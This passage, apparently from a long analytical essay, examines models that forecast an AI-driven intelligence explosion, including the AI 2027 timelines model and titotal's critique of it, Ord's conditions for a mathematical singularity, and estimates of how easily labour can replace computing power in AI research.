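Log-uniform draws are a sensible default for a parameter such as r, because they treat an error by a given factor as equally likely in either direction. They also give the same answer whether the model is written in terms of r or 1/r. But choosing this distribution is a judgement about the parameter, and so is choosing the endpoints, since values beyond them get zero probability. A report that gives only the range omits the distribution, which is part of the forecast.

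### Parameters that move together

A Monte Carlo simulation also needs an assumption about how the parameters relate to one another. If it draws them independently, a high value of one doesn't affect the likely values of the others. But two parameters may be correlated because they have a common cause.

Davidson and Houlden's growth model provides an example. Its formula for the initial speed-up is 30^(α(1+λ)), and its formula for r is λα/β, so both rise with α, the importance of labour relative to computing power. Here are the values with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25:

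| α | Initial speed-up | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 45 | 1.68 |

If labour matters more than expected, both the initial speed-up and the later acceleration are larger. Independent draws often pair a large speed-up with a low r, so on this account they understate the chances of very fast and very slow progress. For example, if an extreme outcome requires two parameters to be in the top quarters of their ranges, it happens in one run in 16 when they are independent, but in one run in four when they always move together.

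Other causes have the opposite effect. Davidson and Houlden point out that if AI speeds up research a lot before full automation, it will use up easy improvements, leaving lower returns and a shorter distance to the limit. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

They discuss a related objection to drawing r and q independently, which is that both depend on λα, so it would be better to draw λα and β and calculate r from them. They reply that the best evidence is about r itself and comes from comparing the growth of research inputs with the growth of outputs. If r is known to be 2, say, a high λα implies a high β. This is a good defence of drawing r directly, but it doesn't address links between r and the initial speed-up.

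The same issue affects the range for improvements on human learning. Multiplying all the high guesses gives a realistic upper end only if the seven gains tend to be high together. If they were independent and log-uniform, about 95% of draws would give a total between 6 and 12 orders of magnitude, a narrower range than 4 to 14.

### Did the paper stress its crudeness enough?

When Davidson posted the paper on LessWrong, a reader objected that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. The reader asked why a fundamentally better learning algorithm should give a gain of 3 to 30 times and not 300 times or 3 million, since known physical limits barely constrain the gain. Davidson answered that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because he tried to estimate the inputs carefully. But he agreed that the input the reader questioned was especially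 poorly grounded, that his range for the distance to limits was too narrow, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

The reader's main concern was that a 40-page paper with growth equations and a Monte Carlo simulation looks rigorous, and most people who want such a forecast won't spend hours finding out which numbers are guesses. Davidson had also introduced the work as an estimate of "exactly" how dramatic the explosion would be. He removed that word and added a statement near the top that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence the results. He said that an earlier draft had contained more caveats but that reviewers had found them excessive.

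Davidson thought the paper did have some evidence about the size of an explosion. The data leave a real chance that r is already below 1, in which case the explosion would be small. Ten years of progress would also require about ten orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, far more than machine learning has achieved. He thought dropping the Monte Carlo simulation would have made the forecast worse and harder to check, because readers couldn't have seen what his assumptions implied or substituted their own.

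The reader was right about the presentation, and Davidson largely conceded the point in his edits. But a vaguer paper would have been harder to correct. Another reader found that the seven high guesses added up to 14 orders of magnitude, not the 12 stated in the paper. Davidson fixed the sum and reran the model with the top of that range at 16 instead of 10. The chance of three or more years of progress in one year hardly changed, while the chance of ten or more rose by about ten percentage points. The chance of 15 or more years within four months went from almost nothing to about 10%. The claim about three years is therefore much less sensitive to this guess than the claims about larger explosions.

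### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, covers the years both before and after full automation and lets computing power grow. The group divides the path to superintelligence into three stages.

The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI system that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. The group estimates when this will happen by extrapolating METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. In the model, these horizons depend on effective compute rather than calendar time, so progress can slow if investment in computing power slows, or speed up as AI takes over more of the coding.

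In the second stage, AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. This stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and makes human researchers obsolete. The third stage runs from there to superintelligence, and progress depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Davidson and Houlden instead convert every improvement in AI into an equivalent number of extra researchers, which the AI Futures group considers a less natural measure.

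Only some of the parameters come from data. The figures for the past growth of time horizons come from METR's measurements. To estimate how quickly research taste will improve, the group looked at how fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures. The group has to project the future growth of computing power and research staff. The time horizon an automated coder would need is largely a judgement, and the group's central value is about 130 years of human work.

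The group also has to judge whether each doubling of the time horizon will be easier than the last. It thinks so, because an AI system that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Switching from this assumption to steady exponential growth delays the automated coder from 2029 to 2034 under the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers. The researcher who built METR's simpler model noted that different values of this one parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

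The group ran a basic sensitivity analysis and found that some parameters matter much more than others. The five main sliders on its public website control the most influential ones, and visitors can also simplify the model by switching off parts of it. They can then easily check whether a disagreement about dates comes from one or two guesses.

The Monte Carlo results for the third stage suggest that acceleration is less likely than Davidson and Houlden's results do. With the median parameters and better research taste as the only source of progress, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last. Doublings get shorter in 38% of runs, whereas progress accelerates at first in about 60% of runs in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. These percentages describe different events because the first leaves out gains from better coding, but both are attempts to estimate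 whether AI research would accelerate without more hardware.

The AI Futures group also built in some correlations, such as a tendency for AI's coding and research taste to improve quickly in the same runs. Doublings shorten at least as sharply as in the group's previous takeoff model in 17% of all runs, but in about 35% of the runs that reach superhuman coding in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure that earlier automation should go with faster progress, because if full automation comes late, companies may by then have so much computing power that progress afterwards is extremely fast.

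The modellers adjust the simulation's probabilities to reach their own forecasts. Eli Lifland's version put the median date for an automated coder in late 2030, but he moved his personal forecast to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He also moved the date by which an automated coder is 90% likely from 2062 to 2085. He raised the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence in under three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and production.

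## The view that such models should not guide forecasts or decisions

Lifland moved one of his model's dates by 23 years because he thought the simulation left things out. Sceptics argue that if a forecaster's judgement can move a simulation's date by decades, the forecast is an opinion, and the equations mostly make it look more precise than it is. People working on economics and climate science made this argument before anyone applied it to AI.

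### Model-land

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, describe model-land as an imaginary world in which the equations are correct and the modeller knows exactly how uncertain each input is. If 58% of runs accelerate there, the probability of acceleration is 58%. Anyone who treats the share of runs as a probability in the real world implicitly assumes that the model's structure is perfect.

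Running a model many times can't account for uncertainty about its equations, because nobody knows how to spread probability over all the equations that might be right. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, a slightly wrong equation can also produce very wrong forecasts even from perfect starting data, which Thompson and Smith call the Hawkmoth Effect. The first problem applies to the equation dA/dt = kA^p, but the Hawkmoth Effect doesn't carry over directly because the equation isn't chaotic.

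How much this matters depends on whether anyone can check the forecasts. A weather model produces a new forecast every six hours for years, so its users learn when to trust it. Thompson and Smith contrast such "weather-like" tasks with "climate-like" ones, where the event happens once or lies far beyond the model's working life. The full automation of AI research is climate-like, though a modeller can check some intermediate predictions.

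"Escape from Model-Land" suggests two ways to get from model results to claims about the real world. For weather-like tasks, modellers should keep testing predictions on data the model hasn't seen. For climate-like tasks, experts should judge how closely the model resembles reality and publish that judgement with the forecast. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did this in 2013, when it gave only about a two-thirds chance that the real temperature in 2100 would fall within the range covering the central 90% of climate model results. By this standard, Lifland's adjustments are good practice, because he published them and gave his reasons.

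Thompson and Smith object more strongly to another common defence, that a model is the best one available. They ask whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, and call it "a nonsense" to use a misleading forecast because nothing better exists. With a network of humanitarian organisations, they found that forecasts of heatwaves in Pakistan are reliable several days ahead, early enough to release emergency funds. For some other hazards, they expect to advise the organisations to disregard the forecast and decide on social and practical grounds.

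### From theory to advice

People can take a model that is adequate for its author's purpose and use it for a different one. *Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020) discusses models in finance and economics whose conclusions people apply to the real world even though the models' assumptions have dubious connections to it. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes Pfleiderer's account of how this starts. A theorist builds a "bookshelf model" with terms that sound like the real world and assumptions that readers don't find absurd enough to dismiss. Somebody then presents its conclusion as advice. If critics attack the assumptions, defenders answer that the model is only theory, or that nobody should judge a model by its assumptions, and then go back to giving the advice.

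Burtsev's rapid-transition scenario would become a chameleon if a newspaper reported it as a forecast that superintelligence will follow AGI within six months. Burtsev calls the scenarios conditional demonstrations to prevent this, but other people can quote the six-month figure without that label.

Pfleiderer wants people to compare a model's assumptions with what they know about the world before taking the model seriously. A reply, *Chameleon models in economics*, argues that economists should test such models rigorously against data instead of rejecting them in advance. Such testing works better in macroeconomics, which has decades of data, than for AI systems that run their own research.

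Saltelli and colleagues, who reviewed how scientists carry out sensitivity analysis, also promote a broader check called sensitivity auditing. An ordinary sensitivity analysis examines how a model's output responds to its inputs. An audit examines the whole process that led from the question to the advice:

- Is anyone using the mathematics to impress people instead of to clarify the question?
- What did the modellers assume without stating it?
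- Did anyone shrink or inflate the uncertainty in the inputs to get the answer they wanted?
- Did the modellers look for the most sensitive assumptions before publication, or leave critics to find them?
- Can outsiders understand the results and reproduce them?
- Does the model address the right question, and who chose that question?
- Did the analysis explore all the uncertain assumptions together?

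These checks require no special data, so they suit unfitted models well. The best-known critique of an AI forecast addresses many of the same issues.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that the group had seen no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. Almost a million people visited the story's website within weeks. One of its five research supplements is a model that forecasts when a leading company will develop a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply.

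In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, examined that model and its code at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* and objected to both the guesses in the model and its structure.

The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's time horizons at 80% reliability, starting from 15 minutes. Each forecaster chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years of human work, and Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months. The simulation extends the horizon to that level, adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast, and then shortens the wait to account for AI's help with research.

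The forecasters weren't sure what shape the growth would take, so they divided the probability between different curves. Lifland gave 45% to a faster-than-exponential curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. (titotal puts the weight at roughly 40%.) The first doubling takes 4.5 months at the median, so the time needed for n doublings is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

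As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, and the total approaches 45 months but never passes it. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months. The table compares this curve with steady doubling every 4.5 months, before any allowance for AI's help with research, and counts 2,000 hours as a year of work:

| Doublings | Time horizon | Months, each doubling 10% shorter | Months, steady doubling |
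|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 18.4 | 22.5 |
| 10 | about 1.5 months of work | 29.3 | 45 |
| 16.3 | 10 years of work | 36.9 | 73.3 |
| 30 | 134,000 years of work | 43.1 | 135 |
| unlimited | infinite | 45 | never |

This is the equation dA/dt = kA^p again, where A is the time horizon and p is about 1.15, because 2^(1−1.15) is roughly 0.9. The form of the equation produces the singularity, but its timing of 45 months depends on the guesses. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10% less, the singularity would come at 90 months. With a 15% reduction, it would come at 30 months.

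The approaching singularity affects the forecast dates even though the simulation stops when the horizon reaches the chosen threshold and so never outputs an infinite horizon. Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, but on this curve the difference delays the superhuman coder by less than eight months. With steady doubling, it would delay it by more than two years.

The starting horizon has even less influence. Suppose AI could only manage tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes. With the same first doubling time, the curve would still reach infinity after 45 months and would reach ten years of work after 44.8 months instead of 36.9. A Reddit user tried this starting value in the full simulation, which includes the slower curves. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still around the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035.

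titotal accepted that an equation can be a useful approximation over a short period even if it fails later. The criticism was that such an unusual curve needs strong evidence. Yet the original model fixed the 10% without explaining the choice and didn't vary it, although it varied the first doubling time from 2.5 to 9 months (an 80% range). A sweep of that one number would have shown how much depended on it.

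### Where the write-up and the code differed

The most consequential mistake concerned AI's help with research. The code multiplied the pace of progress by 1.1 at the start and, with Lifland's median, by 8.5 when superhuman coders arrive. titotal ran the formula backwards and found that it implied progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. The formula also put the multiplier for 2022 well below 1, which would mean that AI had slowed research.

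The cause was a bug in how the code filled in the multipliers between 1.1 and 8.5. Halfway to a superhuman coder, it used their geometric mean, 3.06. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) explains that Lifland had meant to apply this rule only to the extra speed, which is the multiplier minus 1. The geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5 is 0.87, so the multiplier halfway should have been 1.87. The bug made progress over the middle of the simulation much too fast.

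The second method, which the group preferred, begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. The write-up showed an S-shaped curve, fitted to AI's scores with a guessed ceiling of 2.0, that estimated when AI would reach 1.5, the assumed level of the best human. It reported that moving the ceiling between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. But every ceiling in that range is above 1.5, and a curve with a ceiling of 1.4 would never reach 1.5.

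The code didn't use the fitted curve anyway. Each forecaster had entered a range of dates by hand:

| Source of the date | 80% range for reaching 1.5 |
|---|---|
| Fitted curve | early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |

titotal first accused the group of leaving this input out of the write-up, then withdrew the accusation after finding it in a table, but still thought that readers would assume the data had produced the dates. AI Futures Project replied that the write-up gave the adjusted forecasts and a reason for adjusting them. That is a fair answer to a charge of concealment. It doesn't rescue the fitted curve, and the group agreed that the RE-Bench step had basically no point and dropped it from the next model.

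A graph on the *AI 2027* website caused another dispute. It showed a rising curve through METR's data, with a caption saying that each doubling gets 15% easier. The curve didn't come from the model, which used 10%. The graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because the team considered their horizons too short to be meaningful. Members of the team later plotted new AI systems on this graph and said that the results supported their prediction.

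The group apologised, and found that its code hadn't drawn the curve described in the caption either. It still thought the mistake had made its case look weaker, because the graph had higher horizons in 2025 than typical runs of the model, and the same new results would have looked better against the real model. This may be true, but a reader who wanted to test the forecast couldn't have known which curve to use.

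### Six curves through the same history

Even a correct write-up would not have settled which curve to use. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. One was the *AI 2027* curve with new parameter values, in which the time horizon first doubles in 4.6 months and each later doubling takes 8.4% less time than the one before. In the other, the exponent grows with the square of time. Both fit the data about equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite time horizon and the second gives a time horizon of a few months.

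The critique then sets out six possible curves, each with a plausible story about which data to trust:

| Curve | Horizon of 1.5 months of work | Horizon of 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* curve with Jurkovic's medians | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Exponent grows with the square of time | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
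| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorses none of these curves and doesn't consider them equally likely, so the fact that half of them reach 1.5 months by mid-2027 isn't a probability. They show how little 11 points can do to narrow the choice. The full first method has about nine parameters and the second adds around five more, and titotal thought the data couldn't support that many. The group answered that it would have to allow for the extra factors by intuition if the model left them out, and that readers can see them more easily in the model.

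That is a good reason to write the factors down, but not to expect a more accurate date. Thompson and Smith warn that adding detail can make a model less accurate.

### What the group conceded and what it kept

In a comment soon after the critique appeared, Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes, and said the criticisms weren't strong enough to move their overall median significantly. Lifland later added that the criticisms plausibly would move it significantly. According to AI Futures Project, fixing the bug in how the model handled AI's help with research moved the first method's median nine months later. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller ones the group made itself, moved the median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. They lowered the probability of a superhuman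 coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

The median wait, counted from the model's release in April 2025, almost doubled from 28 months to 55. The group calls such corrections normal in a young field, and notes that fixing an error in Davidson's earlier model moved its median earlier, from around 2040 to around 2030. A sceptic could reply that swings this large are the reason not to plan around the dates.

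The group also dropped its argument that the published trend understates the acceleration in growth because companies now release models sooner after training them. As titotal showed, a shrinking delay has the opposite effect. If companies held older models longer before release, those models were finished further apart than they were released, so progress was slower than it looked.

The group had a good answer to titotal's test of the starting horizon, which cut the horizon to nanoseconds but kept the first doubling at 4.5 months. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI should take much longer to complete its first doubling. Under the 10% rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 163 years for its horizon to reach infinity. Whether the starting horizon matters therefore depends on what the analyst holds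 fixed, as do the dates from the basic equation.

thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, largely defends the model but agrees that the nanosecond test shows something wrong with it. His remedy is to delay the acceleration until AI can handle tasks of at least a few minutes. He also agrees that the forecasters should have treated more of the inputs as uncertain, adding that more uncertainty makes faster outcomes more likely as well as slower ones.

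The group kept the accelerating curve, and by December thought it deserved more than 45% of the weight. One argument for the curve is that if an AI ever beats people at tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The infinite horizon also shapes the group's later model.

titotal doubted that the idea of an infinite horizon made sense, since a person with enough time could accomplish an enormous amount. But the group's definition doesn't require an AI to do everything that is possible. It requires the AI to match people at a given success rate. Lifland imagined human programmers working 100 times as fast, with time for 100 independent attempts at each task. If they could recognise a success, a chance of only about 2% per attempt would be enough to pass the 80% mark.

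The other argument is that long tasks all depend on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, while short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge. Improving those shared skills could therefore make many kinds of long tasks possible at about the same time. titotal suspected the reverse for language models, because there are many more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for year-long ones.

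Neither argument explains why each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. Lifland compared the difficulty of different jumps without checking what his answers implied for the model. Comparing hours with weeks suggested that each doubling should be about 7% shorter than the last, while comparing weeks with years suggested 30%. He concluded that the curve bends too much at short horizons compared with long ones, though he considered this weak evidence. The curve also raises the horizon from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. The model counts AI's help with research separately, so something else has to explain that jump, and companies could add few chips or researchers in that time.

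Past data doesn't settle the question either. In METR's data, GPT-3, released in mid-2020, has a horizon of about two seconds. Projected back from 15 minutes in February 2025, ignoring AI's help with research, the accelerating curve reaches two seconds in mid-2019, steady doubling every seven months reaches it around the start of 2020, and steady doubling every 4.5 months reaches it in late 2021. The seven-month doubling comes closest, but the group doubts that a two-second horizon means much for such an early model. It also admits that the accelerating curve's reasonable fit after the bug was fixed was partly luck, because nobody had tested the fit before publication.

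### Whether a flawed model is better than none

Lifland called the model the "least bad" one available. He argues for publishing it because people already make decisions that depend on when AGI will arrive. Someone who goes to law school pays a lot now for a return over several decades, which makes less sense if AGI is close. Ignoring the question amounts to assuming that AGI is far away. AI Futures Project argues that the alternative to modelling is intuition, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". It compares the work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can prepare an army for a war even though they can't predict it.

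Publication also lets others find mistakes, as happened here, and gives forecasters intermediate predictions to check. Thompson and Smith would probably approve of these checks but still reject "least bad" as a reason to rely on a model.

titotal had no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise. The objection was to presenting them as rigorous research, attaching them to a popular story and encouraging people to base life decisions on them. The critique offers no rival forecast and recommends plans that can survive extreme uncertainty. The group agrees with that advice but thinks such plans must allow for AGI arriving soon. It adds that "extreme uncertainty" is too vague to act on by itself. Someone who spreads the arrival of AGI evenly over the next thousand years will plan very differently from someone who gives some weight to the short forecasts of people at AI companies.

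An admirer of titotal's technical work further objected that inaction is also a bet, and that most people are doing almost nothing to prepare for fast AI progress. A student who leaves university to work on AI safety can recover if progress is slow, but a society unprepared for mass unemployment or new weapons may not recover so easily if progress is fast. There may be no AI policy that suits every future, because a government can achieve very different things in two to five years than in two to five decades, and a compromise could work badly in both cases. thezvi likewise thinks titotal applies the standards of physics to a decision that nobody can postpone.

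These are good arguments for preparing, but most of them don't depend on the *AI 2027* model. If fast progress would be disastrous and preparation is cheap, even a small probability justifies preparing, and both 55% and 30% are more than enough. The model's numbers matter more when preparation is expensive. In the earlier example, a government should prepare if the probability of explosive progress is above 37%. If it had used the model's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 as its estimate, the corrections would have reversed its decision.

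The group has since added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which answers much of the complaint about presentation. The two sides still disagree on whether arguments about planning skills and infinite horizons can justify putting nearly half the probability on one family of curves. The group thinks a forecaster has to choose some weight, and that these arguments are the best reasons available. titotal thinks a curve needs strong conceptual support or a good match with data before anyone acts on it, and that this one has neither.

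## Can a sweep reveal that the equation is wrong?

The curve in the *AI 2027* model reached infinity because of its shape, and changing the guessed numbers only moved the date. Every sweep of a single equation has this limitation, because it changes only the numbers. Modellers answer that an analyst can repeat the sweep with other equations, but sceptics reply that nobody can list every equation that might be right.

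A sweep alone can sometimes show that the equation is wrong, for example when no parameter value fits the data. An impossible result at every parameter value is also a warning. Ord points out that physicists often treat a singularity in a model as a sign that the model must break down before that point. But a wrong equation can give results that look reasonable, and then the analyst has to try a different equation to find the problem.

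### Faster than exponential without a singularity

The earlier method for dating a singularity integrates dA/f(A) over every level of A, where f(A) is the rate at which A grows. A singularity occurs only if that integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. Growth is faster than exponential under a weaker condition, that f(A)/A rises without limit. In the usual equation, dA/dt = kA^p, both conditions hold when p is above 1 and both fail otherwise, so a sweep of p never includes a case where growth is faster than exponential but no singularity occurs.

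The earlier example, A log A, meets only the weaker condition. Multiplying it by log(log A) gives still faster growth, again without a singularity, and the series continues indefinitely with further nested logarithms. All these functions are very close to the boundary, because raising the last factor in any of them to a power even slightly above 1 produces a singularity.

A log A could describe real research if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to log A because researchers learn a little from one another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation to A^p partly because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord considers A log A a narrow possibility, because duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily push growth back below the range where it applies.

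An analyst who assumed the wrong one of these equations might not notice for years. The elasticity of A log A, which an analyst would measure as p, is 1 + 1/log A. It is above 1 whenever A is above 1, and it falls very slowly. Suppose A is about 22,000, so that its natural logarithm is 10, and is growing at a rate of 50% a year. The measured p is then 1.1. The table compares the two equations from that point on:

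| Years from now | Growth in A if the equation is kA^1.1 | Growth in A if it is kA log A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.8 times | 17.1 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 657 times |
| 15 | 1 million times | 71,000 times |
| 20 | infinite | 29 million times |

After five years, the two curves differ by only 4%. Measurements of AI progress are noisy, so the analyst could easily miss that difference and keep predicting a singularity in year 20. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. A measured elasticity above 1 is still some evidence for an explosion. Rising growth rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because they can keep rising without producing a singularity. For example, there would be no singularity if AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and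 so on.

### Time around the feedback loop

The equations so far assume that AI improves smoothly and that each improvement helps with research at once. In practice, developers have to design, train and release a new system before it can help them build the next one. If A_n is the level after n rounds, the stepped version of the equation is:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Take f(A) = A² and start with A at 1. The smooth equation has the solution A = 1/(1 − t), which is infinite after one year. The stepped equation, with one round a year, gives this comparison:

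| Level of A | Time with smooth growth | Time with yearly rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| 6 | 0.83 years | 2 years |
| 42 | 0.976 years | 3 years |
| 1,806 | 0.9994 years | 4 years |
| 3.3 million | just under 1 year | 5 years |
| infinity | 1 year | never |

Each round adds a finite amount, and only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, so A is always finite for every choice of f, including e^A.

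Removing the singularity doesn't make progress slow. With ten rounds a year, each adding a tenth of A², A is about 6 after one year and about 26 million after 1.6 years. Growth this fast would still concern someone worried about sudden changes in AI, even though A stays finite.

Ord then lets the length of the rounds change. He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time, and proves that a singularity occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

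- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many rounds. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
- A grows without bound as the rounds continue.

If the total time is infinite, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, so A is still finite then. If A has an upper bound, extra rounds can't take it past that bound. If the total time is finite and A has no upper bound, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date and carry A past every finite level.

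Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on meet the Zeno condition because they add up to 2, whereas the total of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit, although it takes 12,367 generations to pass 10. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets the condition in 1985. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, they then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after takes six months. These times add up to four years, when the singularity arrives. But chip designers face harder problems with each generation, and factories need time to produce new chips.

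Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. In the example with yearly rounds, A multiplies by about 1,800 between years four and five, so it doubles roughly every five weeks. The doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero, but the generation time stays at one year, so there is no singularity.

A process with a singularity can be slower than one without, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it grows to a 620-digit number after four rounds, or just over two years, but there is never a singularity. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This leads to a singularity after about 100 years, but A is still close to 10 after the first decade. A policymaker should therefore ask how soon AI could reach particular levels, not only whether the model reaches infinity.

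Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a minimum. Improving the software around a fixed AI model might take seconds, training a better model takes months, and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would soon run out of gains. He thinks growth could plausibly start at the exponential rate set by human research, accelerate as AI shortens the loop, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and eventually level off. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times. He warns that a tenfold speed-up with no explosion would still fit a decade of human-paced progress into each year.

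A delay in a smooth equation has a similar effect. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, modify the Jones growth model so that today's research uses AI from a fixed time D ago, while the difficulty of new ideas depends on the current level:

dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) × [kA(t − D)]^λ

They prove that any delay above zero removes the singularity, however high the returns to research are. If the returns r are above 1, growth is still faster than exponential, and the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by r over each delay period D. With a delay of three months and r = 1.386, the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months. This fits Burtsev's finding that a delay limits how fast a lead can grow but does not determine whether it grows.

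The proof depends on where the delay enters the equation. Li and colleagues note that it doesn't cover a system in which improvements also help research immediately through another channel. Ord adds that a delay that shrinks to zero fast enough would allow a singularity again. So the conclusion that delays prevent singularities depends on assuming a minimum delay, which is reasonable but which an analyst should state.

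### Research that needs both labour and computing power

Changing how research combines its inputs can decide whether AI progress accelerates at all. In the Davidson and Houlden model, research input is L^α C^(1−α), where L is labour and C is computing power for experiments. Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas form. It assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power. A more general form, called constant elasticity of substitution, is:

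R = [γC^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a laboratory can replace one input with the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a cost-minimising laboratory will raise its ratio of computing power to staff by about σ%. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ equals 1. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

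Suppose computing power stays at 1 and both inputs have equal weight. The table shows how research input responds to more labour:

| Labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30.25 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 100 | 1.9998 |
| 1 million | 250,500 | 1,000 | 1.999998 |

With σ at 0.5, the formula becomes R = 1/(0.5/C + 0.5/L). If C is 1, R can never pass 2, even with unlimited labour. A Cobb-Douglas model has no such limit at any α between 0 and 1, so sweeping α across that whole range would not reveal that a shortage of computing power might stop an explosion.

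Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when growth explodes if AI can replace human researchers and computing power is fixed. In the symbols of the Jones model, their conditions are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth explodes if |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ is larger than β |
| σ equal to 1 | λ(1 − γ) is larger than β |
| σ below 1 | β is negative |

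With the earlier illustrative values of λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and γ = 0.5, growth explodes in the first two rows but not in the last. A negative β would mean that new ideas get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

The sharp boundary at σ = 1 applies to the very long run. With equal weights, the ceiling on research input is twice its starting level if the elasticity σ is 0.5, 16 times if it is 0.8, and 512 times if it is 0.9. An elasticity slightly below 1 would therefore prevent an infinite explosion but might still allow a very large one.

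To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations of one company in one year. They examined how each company's ratio of research computing power to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing power. They then fitted two forms to the same data:

| What labour is combined with | Estimated σ | Standard error |
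|---|---|---|
| Research computing power | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Number of experiments near the scale of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 |

The first estimate makes labour and computing power strong substitutes, which would leave an explosion possible. The second makes labour and large experiments strong complements, which would probably prevent one. (An elasticity can't be negative in this model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

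The forms give different results because they use different prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies used more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But the largest models also grew, so the price of one experiment near their scale rose faster than wages.

We can't tell from the data which form is right. The version with computing power uses better data, but adding training computing power as a control changed its estimate drastically, which should not have happened if that version were correct. A serious weakness of the version with large experiments is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power. They assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed, and they admit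 that the estimate could be badly wrong because of it.

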